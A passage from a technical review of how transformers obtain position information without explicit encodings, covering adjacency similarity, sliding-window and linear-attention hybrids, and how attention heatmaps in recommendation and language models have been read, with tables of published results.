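The output at position 10 has a similarity of 0.95 to the output at position 9, 0.71 to the one at position 5 and 0.32 to the one at position 1. An attention head can use this pattern without the model having to compute positions as numbers, because the head's scores already compare pairs of hidden states. If its query and key matrices are alike, similar states get high scores, so the head favours recent tokens.

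Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, looked for this pattern in small six-layer models they trained on four tasks that need order: adding numbers, reversing a string of digits, finding where a digit first appears, and working out how a list has been reordered. For each token, they took pairs of tokens up to that point and checked whether the nearer token in each pair had the more similar hidden state. The adjacency score is the share of pairs where it did, which is about 0.5 for random states and 1 for a perfect pattern.

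Before the first attention layer, the scores were close to 0.5. After it, they rose to between 0.97 and 0.99 in untrained models. Zuo and colleagues also calculated a version of the score from the variance of each state's entries, to test Chi and colleagues' explanation. The scores for the trained models were:

| Task | Similarity, layer 1 | Similarity, layer 2 | Similarity, layer 6 | Variance, layer 1 | Variance, layer 2 | Variance, layer 6 |
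|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Reversal | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Indexing | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Reordering | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.43 |

After the first layer, variance is a better guide to order than similarity in three of the four tasks. Similarity is better in most of the later layers, and by layer 6 variance is almost useless as a guide to order in the addition and reordering tasks.

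The pattern also depends on the size of the initial weights. When they had a standard deviation of 0.002 or 0.02, the untrained models had adjacency scores of 0.97 or more. At 0.2, the score after the first layer was 0.55. Multiplying both the query and key weights by 10 multiplies the attention scores by 100. In a model of this size, the standard deviation of the attention scores rises from about 0.15 to 15, so a few random tokens receive nearly all the attention. The outputs of neighbouring tokens then no longer average the same values. Both the similarity pattern and the shrinking variance therefore require flat attention at the start of training.

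Zuo and colleagues then trained probes to predict position from the full attention output, its variance, or its similarity to the output at the last position. They trained the probes on the digits 5 to 9 and tested them on 0 to 4, so that a probe couldn't succeed by memorising particular inputs. Similarity gave the best predictions in almost every layer.

In untrained models, the full output gave the worst predictions, although it contains all the information in the variance. Chi and colleagues' probe had succeeded on the full hidden states of an untrained model, and the difference probably comes from the data. A probe trained on five digits can learn patterns specific to their embeddings, and these fail on new digits. Chi and colleagues used random vectors, which had no such patterns to learn.

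The trained models solved nearly all the test problems, but neither similarity nor variance predicted position perfectly. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the two signals probably can't fully explain how the models use order. They found no adjacency pattern in a bidirectional model, even though they had given it position encodings so that it would train.

### Sliding windows keep the signal in long texts

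Zuo and colleagues used inputs of at most 32 tokens. In longer texts, averages over all the tokens so far become almost identical for neighbouring tokens. Dawes and colleagues, at the AI company Zyphra, studied hybrid models that avoid this problem by alternating two kinds of layer. In the global layers, which have no position encoding, a token can attend to all earlier tokens. In the sliding-window layers, it can attend only to the last $w$ tokens, including itself.

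Suppose a sliding-window layer averages its $w$ values evenly. Two outputs that are $d$ places apart share $w-d$ values, each of which adds $1/w^2$ to their dot product. Both outputs have length $1/\sqrt w$, so dividing by the product of the lengths gives

$$c_{\text{window}}(d)=\frac{(w-d)/w^2}{1/w}=1-\frac dw$$

for distances up to $w$, and 0 beyond that. For a global layer, the rule $\sqrt{k/m}$ from above applies. With positions counted from 0, the output at position $i$ averages $i+1$ values, so

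$$c_{\text{global}}(d)=\sqrt{\frac{i-d+1}{i+1}}$$

The two formulas give very different results in long texts:

| Distance | Window of 128 tokens | Global layer, position 1,000 | Global layer, position 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.992 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.922 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| 64 | 0.500 | 0.968 | 0.996 |
| 128 | 0 | 0.934 | 0.992 |

Between distances of 10 and 64, the similarity falls by 0.42 in the sliding-window layer, but in the global layer it falls by only 0.03 at position 1,000 and 0.003 at position 8,000. In the sliding-window layer, the similarity at a given distance is also the same throughout the text, apart from the first few tokens. A single sliding-window layer can't distinguish a distance of 200 from one of 2,000, since the similarity is 0 for both. Stacking layers extends the range, because each layer averages states that are already mixtures of earlier states.

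Dawes and colleagues trained hybrid models with 120 million and 350 million parameters, on 12 billion and 24 billion tokens. The texts were 8,192 tokens long, and the windows ranged from 64 to 4,096 tokens. In the main runs, the sliding-window layers used RoPE. In other runs, no layer had a position encoding. The researchers then used textbook chapters to measure how similar the hidden states were at every distance up to 4,096 tokens.

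Before training, the first layer's outputs behaved as the formulas predict. With a window of 128, the similarity had the same steep profile everywhere in the text, unlike in a global layer. The recency pattern in the hidden states grew stronger with training and from layer to layer.

At first, the global layers scored recent tokens almost no higher than distant ones, because random query and key matrices don't give similar states higher scores on average. Early in training, these layers began to give recent tokens higher scores, which gave them a form of relative position even though their own formula contains none.

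Neighbouring passages of ordinary text often share a topic, which could make their hidden states similar regardless of the windows. To check this, Dawes and colleagues also ran the trained models on random tokens. The recency pattern remained in the hidden states but appeared less consistently in the scores. In models with RoPE, its strength no longer clearly depended on window size.

Models with smaller windows predicted text better, even though they used less computation. When the sliding-window layers had no position encoding and the windows were large, training failed. Dawes and colleagues suggest that these models lacked a strong enough recency signal. That can't be the whole explanation, since other researchers have trained models of similar size with only global NoPE layers, though on shorter texts. A large window also changes which tokens the layer can attend to, so the comparison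 doesn't isolate the effect of recency. A more direct test would be to remove the recency pattern from a trained model and measure how much its predictions worsen.

Hybrid models seem to represent the distance between tokens but not their absolute positions. Dawes and colleagues describe experiments by the designers of SWAN-GPT, a 2025 hybrid of this type, in which probes could predict absolute position in models with only global NoPE layers but not in hybrids. A global layer in a hybrid could still count tokens using Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction, so training apparently doesn't develop that ability when nearby layers already provide distance.

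### Hybrid designs and released models

SWAN-GPT, RNoPE-SWA and iRoPE all use RoPE in some layers and no position encoding (NoPE) in others. In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) explain how this helps with texts longer than those in training. The RoPE layers attend only to a limited window, so every distance they use also occurred in training. The NoPE layers attend to the whole text and have no rotations that could go out of range. Their attention still spreads out as the text grows, so Liu and colleagues scale its scores with the logarithm of the length. For a model trained on 4,096 tokens, the multiplier is 1.33 at 65,536 tokens.

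These models still depend on word order. Their NoPE layers receive hidden states that already contain position information from other layers, so the models don't show that position information is unnecessary.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues support this reading. The researchers trained models with 376 million to 1 billion parameters on 4,096-token texts and compared different mixtures of attention. Hybrids of RoPE and NoPE had lower perplexity than models with RoPE in every layer and did better on long texts. But when the researchers varied the share of NoPE heads, three RoPE heads for every NoPE head usually worked best, and more NoPE heads made the models worse at handling texts beyond the training length.

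The other layers don't need an explicit encoding to supply order. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters released in July 2026, has no position encoding in any layer. Of the 93 layers listed in Kimi's model card, 24 use a memory-saving form of global attention and 69 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a type of linear attention. A linear attention layer keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it at every token, much as a recurrent network does, instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. According to SGLang, whose software runs the model, Kimi K3 gets its position information from this recurrence.

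A simple version of such a layer shows how it encodes order. Suppose that at each step the layer halves the old summary and adds the new token. After a, b, c, the summary is

$$\tfrac14a+\tfrac12b+c$$

After b, a, c, it is

$$\tfrac12a+\tfrac14b+c$$

One recurrent layer can therefore distinguish these sequences at their last token, which one causal attention layer without position encodings can't do. KDA is more complicated because each token's content affects how much of the old summary the layer keeps and what it overwrites.

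Dawes and colleagues approximate KDA by assuming that a token's contribution shrinks by a fixed factor $\lambda$ at every step. The similarity between outputs $d$ places apart is then about $\lambda^d$. With $\lambda=0.99$, the similarity is 0.90 at a distance of 10 and 0.53 at a distance of 64, however long the text is. They also trained models that alternate KDA and global NoPE layers, and found the same recency pattern as with sliding windows.

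In Kimi K3, three KDA layers come before each global layer, and one more global layer comes at the end, so the global layers always receive hidden states that have passed through a recurrence. In its launch post, Kimi (2026) presents KDA mainly as an efficient way to scale attention. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) also credits the hybrid design with making million-token inputs practical. K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps all 69 KDA layers. In the other 24 layers, as Raschka describes, each token now attends to at most 2,048 selected positions instead of the whole text.

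*Nirvana* (2025), a model that combines linear attention with sliding windows, gives a more direct reason for leaving out RoPE. Adding RoPE to the sliding-window layers didn't improve the model's average accuracy on ordinary language tests. On 8,000-token texts, longer than those in training, the RoPE version found a hidden item in only 0.2 per cent of cases on one retrieval test and 4.4 per cent on another, far below the version without RoPE. Its designers argue that the linear attention layers already capture position, so RoPE adds computation and makes longer texts harder to handle.

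The evidence from smaller developers is less clear. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (Santillana, 2026) describes a model that reads screenshots of security software and leaves RoPE out of every fourth layer. In a test with nine fields, a version with RoPE in every layer read one more field correctly. Santillana treats the comparison as unresolved because the model's existing weights didn't fit all the versions equally well and every version scored very low.

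The same approach works for images and video, where position has more than one dimension. *Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Adobe's image and video generator, which combines KDA with global attention and has no position encodings. The model processes a video frame by frame and each frame row by row, so KDA supplies an order. Vertically adjacent patches are a whole row apart in that sequence, so short convolutions before each KDA layer combine each patch with its neighbours in space and time.

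Ge and colleagues trained Chimera on five-second clips and then generated 30-second videos. Over the last five seconds, its error on a standard measure of image quality rose by 6.5 per cent, while the error of an earlier model with full attention rose by more than 50 per cent. They attribute the smaller rise to Chimera's lack of position encodings, but the two models also differ in their attention layers and convolutions.

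## Attention maps in recommendation models

A sequential recommendation model takes the items a person has chosen as its tokens and predicts the next item they will watch, buy or click. Such a model may have only two attention layers with one head each, so a few small heatmaps can show most of its attention. Several papers print these heatmaps for the same model with and without position encodings, and these comparisons are the clearest published pictures of attention flattening.

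To test a model, researchers hide the last item of each history and have the model rank candidates for that position. Recall@20 is the share of histories in which the hidden item ranks in the top 20, and hit rate@10 is the same measure for the top 10. NDCG@10 also gives higher ranks a higher score. A hidden item at rank $r$ scores $1/\log_2(r+1)$ if it is in the top 10 and 0 otherwise, so rank 1 scores 1, rank 2 scores 0.63 and rank 10 scores 0.29. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) uses $1/r$ instead, which puts even more weight on the top ranks.

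### SASRec

Kang and McAuley (2018) adapted the causal transformer to sequential recommendation in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*. Their model, SASRec, adds a learned position vector to each item embedding. They tested it on film ratings from MovieLens-1M, Amazon reviews of beauty products and video games, and reviews from the game store Steam.

The heatmaps show the model's attention weights on the last 15 positions at the last 15 time steps, computed from all the training histories. Each cell is an average over the histories long enough to fill it. On MovieLens, the first layer of the full model gave more weight to recent films, and the second layer did so more strongly. In the model without position vectors, the weights were "essentially uniformly distributed over previous items".

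The heatmap covers only a small part of a long history. If a user has rated 160 films and attention is uniform, the last 15 films receive about 9 per cent of the weight, and the heatmap does not show the other 91 per cent.

Kang and McAuley also removed parts of the model one at a time and measured NDCG@10:

| Version | Beauty | Games | Steam | MovieLens-1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.3142 | 0.5360 | 0.6306 | 0.5905 |
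| No position vectors | 0.3183 | 0.5301 | 0.6036 | 0.5772 |
| No residual connections | 0.2591 | 0.4303 | 0.5693 | 0.5535 |
| No attention layers | 0.2620 | 0.4745 | 0.5588 | 0.4830 |

Without position vectors, the score fell by 2.3 per cent on MovieLens, 4.3 per cent on Steam and 1.1 per cent on Games, but rose by 1.3 per cent on Beauty. Kang and McAuley suggest that leaving the vectors out may suit sparse data with short histories. Beauty users average 7.6 actions, compared with 163.5 on MovieLens. But the rise on Beauty is too small to be strong evidence for this, and in the paper's main comparison the full model scores 0.3219 on Beauty, higher than the version without position vectors.

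### Why the loss is so small

On MovieLens, attention changes from clearly concentrated on recent films to evenly spread, yet NDCG@10 falls by only 0.0133. The drop would be the same if the hidden film slipped from first to second place for 3.6 per cent of users and kept its rank for everyone else.

Removing the position vectors lowers SASRec's score by only a small percentage, partly because the model always has access to the most recent item. It predicts from that item's hidden state, and the residual connections carry the item's embedding past the attention layers to the output. The version with no attention layers uses only that item and still reaches 82 per cent of the full score on MovieLens. Attention adds the remaining 0.1075, and removing the position vectors loses about an eighth of that gain. On Steam, it loses 38 per cent of the gain. The usual comparison, which measures the loss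 against the full score, therefore makes position look less useful to attention than it is.

The model without position vectors also keeps some information about the order of the earlier items, because the causal mask lets a second layer distinguish orders that a single layer can't. Kang and McAuley overlook this when they write that for this version "their order doesn't matter". A bidirectional model has no causal mask and, in the usual design, no other way to tell which item came last without position vectors. *Match4Rec* (2020) reports that removing position encodings from its bidirectional recommender lowered MRR on the same film ratings from 0.4973 to 0.2955. This 41 per cent drop was far larger than the loss in Kang and McAuley's model. On Beauty, Games and Steam, *Match4Rec*'s MRR fell by 4 to 11 per cent.

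The test may also have understated the loss. Kang and McAuley ranked each hidden item against only 100 random others, which shrinks score differences near the top of the ranking. Suppose the hidden film ranks tenth among all 3,416 films. A random sample of 100 leaves out all nine films above it about three times in four, so the hidden film usually comes first. Moving from tenth place to first would raise its NDCG@10 from 0.29 to 1 in a full ranking, but only from about 0.9 to 1 on average in the sampled test. Huang (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation Beyond the LLM Paradigm*, lists this kind of sampling among the field's known problems, along with popular benchmarks in which order matters little.

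The remaining possibility is that the averaging made attention without position vectors look uniform when it wasn't. This is easier to examine in P2MAM, a simpler model.

### P2MAM

Peng, Tai and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Preference Enhanced Mixed Attentive Model for Session-based Recommendation*, designed P2MAM for short anonymous sessions, such as one visit to an online shop. Its first attention step has a single learned query $q$, which is the same for every session. With $v_j$ for the embedding of the item in place $j$ and $p_j$ for the position vector, the weights are

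$$\alpha_j=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q\cdot(v_j+p_j)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

A second step uses the result as a new query over the same items. The model has no causal mask, and neither step treats the last item differently. Without $p_j$, the model therefore makes the same recommendations for any order of the items in a session, which isn't true of SASRec.

Peng and colleagues plotted the attention weights of the first step, with one row for each session length up to eight items. On YC, a set of clicks from the Yoochoose shopping data, the full model put much more weight on the last item than on earlier ones. Without position vectors, the weights differed little across positions. On LF, which records the artists that Last.fm users listened to, the second-to-last item had more weight than the last. For sessions of more than four items, the LF map looked much the same without position vectors.

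| Measure | YC, with | YC, without | LF, with | LF, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | 0.7277 | 0.6896 | 0.2454 | 0.2449 |
| MRR@20 | 0.3085 | 0.2744 | 0.0840 | 0.0804 |

Without position vectors, Recall@20 fell by 5.2 per cent on YC and by 0.2 per cent on LF. Peng and colleagues take the YC attention maps as further evidence that position vectors are important, but they take the same kind of map on LF as a sign that position may not be critical there. Both conclusions already followed from the recall figures, so the maps add little.

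On LF, removing the position vectors lowered MRR@20 by 4.3 per cent, so they seem to have helped the model order its top 20 even though they hardly changed which items got in. The attention maps could fail to show this because P2MAM adds position vectors to the values as well as to the keys. If two items have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the output contains $0.7p_1+0.3p_2$. Swapping the items and keeping each one's weight gives $0.3p_1+0.7p_2$, so the output depends on order even if position has no effect on the weights. The benefit isn't consistent, though. In a simpler version of P2MAM with only the first attention step, removing the position vectors left MRR@20 on LF almost unchanged and raised recall@20 from 0.2301 to 0.2360.

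### Sharp attention under a flat average

As explained earlier, when a first layer has no position information, averaging its attention map over items in random order flattens everything except the diagonal, no matter how sharp the attention is in each history. This applies to SASRec's flat map, which shows the first layer. In P2MAM, averaging flattens the diagonal too, because the query doesn't come from any item.

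Real histories aren't in random order, so a flat map carries some information. If shoppers tended to end their sessions on high-scoring items, the YC map would show more attention on the last position even without position vectors. Any unevenness that remains in the LF map without position vectors must likewise come from which artists tend to appear where.

Averaging attention maps can create a pattern that no single map contains. Suppose one SASRec user has two items, another has ten, and attention is uniform for both. The most recent item has an average weight of $(1/2+1/10)/2=0.30$, while the third most recent, which only the second user has, averages 0.10. The averaged map would give recent items more weight, although neither user's attention does. Kang and McAuley found that SASRec attended to more recent items on Beauty than on MovieLens, and Beauty's short and varied histories may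 account for part of that difference. P2MAM's maps don't have this problem because each row covers sessions of one length.

Some evidence suggests that the weights in single histories are uneven. Kang and McAuley averaged SASRec's weights between two sets of 200 films and found higher weights between films of the same genre. *Sequential Recommendation via Stochastic Self-Attention* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows SASRec's map for one user with a long history, and only a few items stand out. But that model had position vectors, so we can't be sure from its map what happens without them.

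Peng and colleagues made a more useful comparison by testing a model that averages the items in a session, giving them all equal weight. On YC its recall@20 was 0.6620, while the simpler P2MAM without position vectors reached 0.6754. The learned weights apparently helped, even though the averaged attention map for YC looked flat. On LF the two models were almost level, at 0.2366 and 0.2360, so the learned weights may have been close to equal, or uneven in a way that didn't help. On TM, a small set of shopping logs, averaging reached 0.3780 and beat both the full P2MAM, at 0.3438, and all the older models in the paper's comparison.

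Luo, He and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on MovieLens in *Learning Positional Attention for Sequential Recommendation*. With equal weights in every layer, NDCG@10 was 0.0986, 17 per cent below SASRec's 0.1186. This loss is far larger than the one SASRec suffered without position vectors in 2018, which suggests that SASRec without them wasn't averaging evenly throughout. But the two experiments differ in other ways. Luo and colleagues ranked each hidden film against all the others, and their model with equal weights couldn't become selective in its second layer, a layer that the flat SASRec map doesn't cover.

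Two further plots would settle the question directly. One would show the entropy of each history's weights, divided by its maximum and calculated before any averaging. The other would show how much the weight in each cell varies from history to history, for histories of the same length. For four items in random order, three very different heads all have an averaged weight of 0.25 in every cell:

| Weights in each history | Standard deviation of a cell | Entropy as a share of the maximum |
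|---|---|---|
| 0.25 on every item | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 on one item, 0.1 on the others | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| All on one item | 0.43 | 0 |

The variation is also tied to the effective length from earlier. If all $n$ cells of a row have the same mean, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j\alpha_j^2\Big]=\frac1n+\sum_j\mathrm{Var}(\alpha_j)$$

An averaged map shows only the mean weight, $1/n$. A third option is to sort the weights in each row from largest to smallest before averaging, which keeps a sharp peak visible wherever it occurs in the row.

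### Later studies of recommendation models

Nabiev and Frolov (2026), in *Position-Aware Sequential Attention for Accurate Next Item Recommendations*, repeated the SASRec comparison on seven datasets. They tuned each version separately on each dataset, which is fairer to the model without encodings than reusing another model's settings. These are the NDCG@10 scores:

| Dataset | No encoding | Added vectors | RoPE |
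|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M (films) | 0.0715 | 0.0758 | 0.0817 |
| Amazon Beauty | 0.0316 | 0.0328 | 0.0347 |
| Yelp (local businesses) | 0.0158 | 0.0164 | 0.0164 |
| Gowalla (places visited) | 0.0477 | 0.0434 | 0.0454 |
| Zvuk (music) | 0.0083 | 0.0081 | 0.0106 |
| Yambda likes (music) | 0.0147 | 0.0145 | 0.0148 |
| Yambda listens (music) | 0.0095 | 0.0095 | 0.0114 |

On MovieLens, the model without encodings did 5.7 per cent worse than the one with added vectors, more than twice the loss from 2018. It also did worse on Beauty, where Kang and McAuley had seen a gain from removing them, though this was a smaller version of the data. Across all seven datasets, removing the added vectors lowered performance on three, raised it on three and made no difference on one. The model without encodings beat RoPE only on Gowalla.

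The heatmaps come from the Yambda listening data. Without position encodings, the map was "almost uniform". Added position vectors shifted attention slightly towards one end, and RoPE made it fade smoothly with distance. The first two models have the same NDCG@10, even though their maps visibly differ. The caption doesn't make clear whether the maps show an average or one user's attention.

Nabiev and Frolov also propose a method whose attention weights decline steadily from the current item back. They read this as a strict preference for recent items. But the method mixes each position's value with those of earlier positions before applying the attention weights, so weight on the latest position also draws in older items. Its map therefore can't be compared cell by cell with the others.

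Added vectors may do so little partly because of how SASRec numbers positions. Huang points out that SASRec learns to predict every item in a history in a single pass. The item just before the target is in slot 49 for one prediction and slot 50 for the next, so no vector stands for "just before the target". Attention can still learn to infer distance from the slot vectors of the query and the key, whereas RoPE supplies it. Luo and colleagues found that SASRec's learned vectors are more alike for nearby slots, but they measured this without the query and key matrices, so it's only a rough guide to what attention does with the vectors.

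Luo and colleagues then built two models whose attention weights depend on position alone. The better one beat SASRec's hit rate on all five of their datasets. On MovieLens, even a fixed pattern in which the weights decay exponentially with distance reached an NDCG@10 of 0.1283, above SASRec's 0.1186. On Yelp, the same pattern scored 0.0337, barely above the 0.0336 from equal weights. Giving recent items more weight improves accuracy a lot on MovieLens but very little on Yelp, so the absence of this pattern from an attention map isn't enough to predict how much accuracy a model has lost.

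Confirming differences of 1 or 2 per cent also takes repeated runs. López-Ávila, Du and colleagues trained recommenders on four Amazon datasets for *Positional encoding is not the same as context* (2024). They argue that the usual five runs are too few. Without positional encodings, NDCG varied about eleven times as much between runs on the Fashion data as on Beauty. They also report that CARCA, a recommender that takes timestamps as input, performed worse with absolute encodings than with none.

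A model that has timestamps can recover order without a position encoding, which complicates comparisons between models with and without one. *FuXi-$\gamma$* (2025) reports that its model's item embeddings and time signal already supplied part of the position information, and that the least useful blocks of its position weights could be deleted after training without losing accuracy. *Rotate Both Ways* (2025) found that rotating queries and keys by timestamp worked better than rotating them by place in the sequence, on both film ratings and a company's private data.

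The broadest comparison so far is *Rethinking Positional Encoding and Interaction Granularity for CTR Prediction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used three models and four datasets to predict whether users would click on items they were shown. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a clicked item above an unclicked one. On KuaiRand, a set of short-video logs, a model called OneTrans reached an AUC of 0.7694 without positional encoding and scored lower with each of seven existing encodings.

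Zhang and colleagues conclude that most existing position encodings don't outperform using none, but an encoding came out ahead in nearly half of their comparisons (38 of 84). Of these wins, 32 came from the 42 comparisons on KuaiRec and TaobaoAd, and only 6 from the 42 on KuaiRand and the Tencent advertising data. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between the three random seeds. Every model kept its timestamps, so even those without an encoding had some information about order.

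On the Tencent dataset, OneTrans had an AUC of 0.6067 without a position encoding, and none of the seven existing encodings improved on that. Zhang and colleagues then designed two encodings, one for an item's place in the history and one for the time between that item and the prediction. In their full model, which also groups items by time, the AUC was 0.6337 with both encodings and about 0.607 when either was removed. Testing only one of them would have made position information look useless on this dataset.

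## Attention maps in language models

A small recommendation model has only one or two attention maps per input, but a language model can have hundreds, so anyone who shows one must choose a layer, a head and a text. Researchers have used such maps to argue that causal models don't need position encodings, and to argue for one kind of encoding over another. The maps are usually accurate, but several of the conclusions don't follow from them.

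### A diagonal without position encodings

An early case against position encodings comes from Irie, Zeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Language Modeling with Deep Transformers*. They trained causal models for speech recognition, with and without sinusoidal encodings, and got these perplexities on the test data:

| Layers | Sinusoidal encoding | No encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| 24 | 60.8 | 59.2 |
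| 42 | 57.7 | 56.8 |

The models without encodings did better at every depth, though their lead shrank from 2.7 to 0.9. The short inputs probably helped them. Each input was a single sentence of about 20 words, and Haviv and colleagues later found that encodings matter more on longer inputs.

Irie and colleagues plotted the attention of the 24-layer models. In the first layer, the model with positional encodings attended to groups of two or three neighbouring words. The model without them attended mainly to the current word, which produced a diagonal in the plot. Irie and colleagues concluded from the diagonal that this model "is aware of the position of the new input".

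The conclusion doesn't follow, because a word can also attend to itself by matching its own content. In the earlier numerical example, "dog" did this without any position information.

Repeated words can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose "verandah" gives itself a weight of 0.9 the first time it appears, nine times as much as all the other words together. When it appears again, both copies have the same key, so they must get the same weight. If the exponentials of the other words' scores still add up to the same total, each copy gets 9/19, or about 0.47. A head that detected the newest position would instead keep 0.9 on the latest copy. The first layer doesn't need this test, because equal keys give equal scores whatever the model has learned.

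The map also shows that at words such as "the", "and" and "to", the model attended to the start-of-sentence token instead of the current word. This suggests that the head does not simply attend to the newest position, because it would then attend to the current word every time.

Barbero and colleagues prove this more generally. They define a diagonal head as one that can bring each token's attention weight on itself arbitrarily close to 1, up to some maximum text length. They show that a NoPE head can't do this, using a text with repeated tokens as a counterexample. The same holds for previous-token heads. In a deeper layer, however, two copies of a word can have different hidden states, so a diagonal there might depend on position.

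Layers 4 to 9 are better evidence for position awareness in Irie and colleagues' model, because they attend to a local window, and a head needs some information about order to find nearby words. Layers 2 and 3 could provide that information, since they spread their weight over roughly all the words, and uniform averaging makes neighbouring hidden states similar.

This evidence is also incomplete. Neighbouring words are often related in meaning, so the windows could partly reflect content. Running the model on shuffled words would test this. The blurred layers may be left over from the start of training, when attention is nearly uniform, but the paper includes no map of an untrained model for comparison.

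The model with sinusoidal encodings had much the same blurred and local layers, so blurred attention isn't a sign of missing position information. In the 2025 review of this work, Irie argues that uniform attention in an early layer helps a model distinguish similar sequences by giving it access to the whole context. This argument is sounder than the one based on the diagonal, but it applies equally to the model with encodings.

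### Positional heads in Gemma

With RoPE, a diagonal in an attention map can come from position alone. In Google's Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found heads that attend to the current token and others that attend to the previous one, apparently regardless of the words.

The evidence came from the queries and keys as well as the maps. A head needs RoPE's fast-rotating pairs to single out one position, because the slowest pairs turn by only about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. Averaged over ten Shakespeare quotations, most of Gemma's queries and keys were largest in the slow pairs. Two of the 16 heads in the first layer, a diagonal head and a previous-token head, stood out for using the fast pairs.

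Another head combines position and content. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. In "I'm", for example, the "m" attends to the apostrophe. A reader looking at a map of a text full of contractions could easily mistake this head for a previous-token head.

It's less clear how much these heads help the model. A diagonal head mostly repeats what the residual connection already does, and Barbero and colleagues suggest that it may be a training "bug". They also trained 2-billion-parameter models from scratch with some of the rotations removed:

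| Rotations | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity on FlanV2 (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Without the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Without the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| None (NoPE) | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Removing the fastest rotations, which Gemma's positional heads depend on, hardly changed the results. The heads may still be useful, because the new models could have formed similar ones from the remaining pairs, the fastest of which still turns by 0.1 radians per token.

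### Word and position scores in BERT

BERT adds position vectors to its word embeddings, so a first-layer attention score has four parts, two of which compare a word with a position. In *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, Ke, He and Liu (2020) plotted the four parts separately for a trained BERT model and a batch of sentences, and the two word-position parts looked uniform. Ke and colleagues concluded that words have little to do with absolute positions and that these two parts only add noise. Their new scheme, TUPE, drops the word-position parts and gives words and positions separate query and key matrices.

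Averaging may have made the mixed parts look more uniform than they are. The caption implies that each cell combines many sentences. Suppose "however" scores 2 higher against early positions than late ones, and "too" scores 2 higher against late positions than early ones. If the two words are equally common at a given position, their average score there is the same against early and late positions, even though each word's own scores differ between the two.

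The descriptions "uniform" and "noisy" are also in tension, because a truly uniform part adds the same number to every score in a row and so can't change the attention weights. The mixed parts can add noise only if they vary within single sentences in ways the plots don't show.

Ke and colleagues also tested the changes by training models, which is much stronger evidence. These are the average scores on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests:

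| Version | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| BERT with its usual position vectors | 82.96 |
| Separate matrices, all four parts | 83.64 |
| Separate matrices, mixed parts dropped | 83.81 |
| The same, with special treatment for the summary token | 84.47 |

The summary token is the special token that BERT's classifier reads. Dropping the mixed parts accounts for only 0.17 of the total gain of 1.51. Dropping them raised the score on a sentence-similarity test from 87.47 to 88.97 but lowered the score on RTE, a small test of logical inference, from 71.31 to 69.54. Because scores changed this much in both directions, the gain of 0.17 could easily be chance.

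Ke and colleagues conclude only that removing the mixed parts doesn't affect performance. The plots were therefore a good guide to which parts could be removed. Nearly all of the improvement came from the separate matrices and the summary token, and the case for those changes doesn't depend on the plots.

### Measuring the distance between maps

Kazemnejad and colleagues' finding that NoPE attention most resembles that of a model with T5's distance term rests on a formula, not on judging maps by eye. The formula uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for two identical rows of weights and $\ln 2$, or 0.69, for two rows that share no tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues average it over the $T$ rows of two heads, $P$ and $Q$, and then take the closest pair of heads in layer $l$ of models $A$ and $B$:

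$$D(P,Q)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{JSD}(P_t\,\|\,Q_t),\qquad D^{(l)}(A,B)=\min_{P\in A_l,\;Q\in B_l}D(P,Q)$$

For the idealised four-token maps from the first section, the formula gives a distance of 0.52 between the diagonal and previous-token maps. The uniform map is only 0.23 from each of them, although it contains neither pattern. Uniform attention is moderately close to every pattern, including sharp patterns that are far from each other.

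This adds to the earlier doubts about the result. If the NoPE model's heads were fairly even, its closest match might simply be the model with the most even heads.

Kazemnejad and colleagues included one useful baseline, the distance between two NoPE models trained from different random seeds, which shows how close two models of the same design are. A second baseline would show how close two unrelated heads are by chance. One could compute it by shuffling the earlier tokens' weights within each row, which keeps the row's entropy but destroys its pattern, and measuring the distance again.

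Kazemnejad and colleagues also examined how far back each model attended when adding numbers with written intermediate steps. The NoPE and T5 models put much of their attention weight on both nearby and distant tokens. The ALiBi model strongly favoured nearby tokens, while the models with RoPE and sinusoidal encodings spread their attention more evenly. The NoPE and T5 models were also the most accurate, so the researchers suggest that attending both near and far works best.

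The curves average over all layers and heads, so they can't show whether individual heads attend both near and far or whether some attend near and others far. The match with accuracy is also weak evidence. Of the five schemes, NoPE and T5 had similar curves, as did RoPE and sinusoidal encodings. If accuracy were unrelated to the curves, the two most accurate schemes would still be one of these pairs one time in five.

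### Texts of one repeated token

Many heads in trained language models give a large share of their weight to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads in which the first token's average weight was above 0.3. On inputs of 64 tokens, like theirs, uniform attention would give it an average of 0.07. They tried ordinary text, random tokens, and a single token repeated throughout:

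| Model | Position encoding | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Learned vectors | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | RoPE | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
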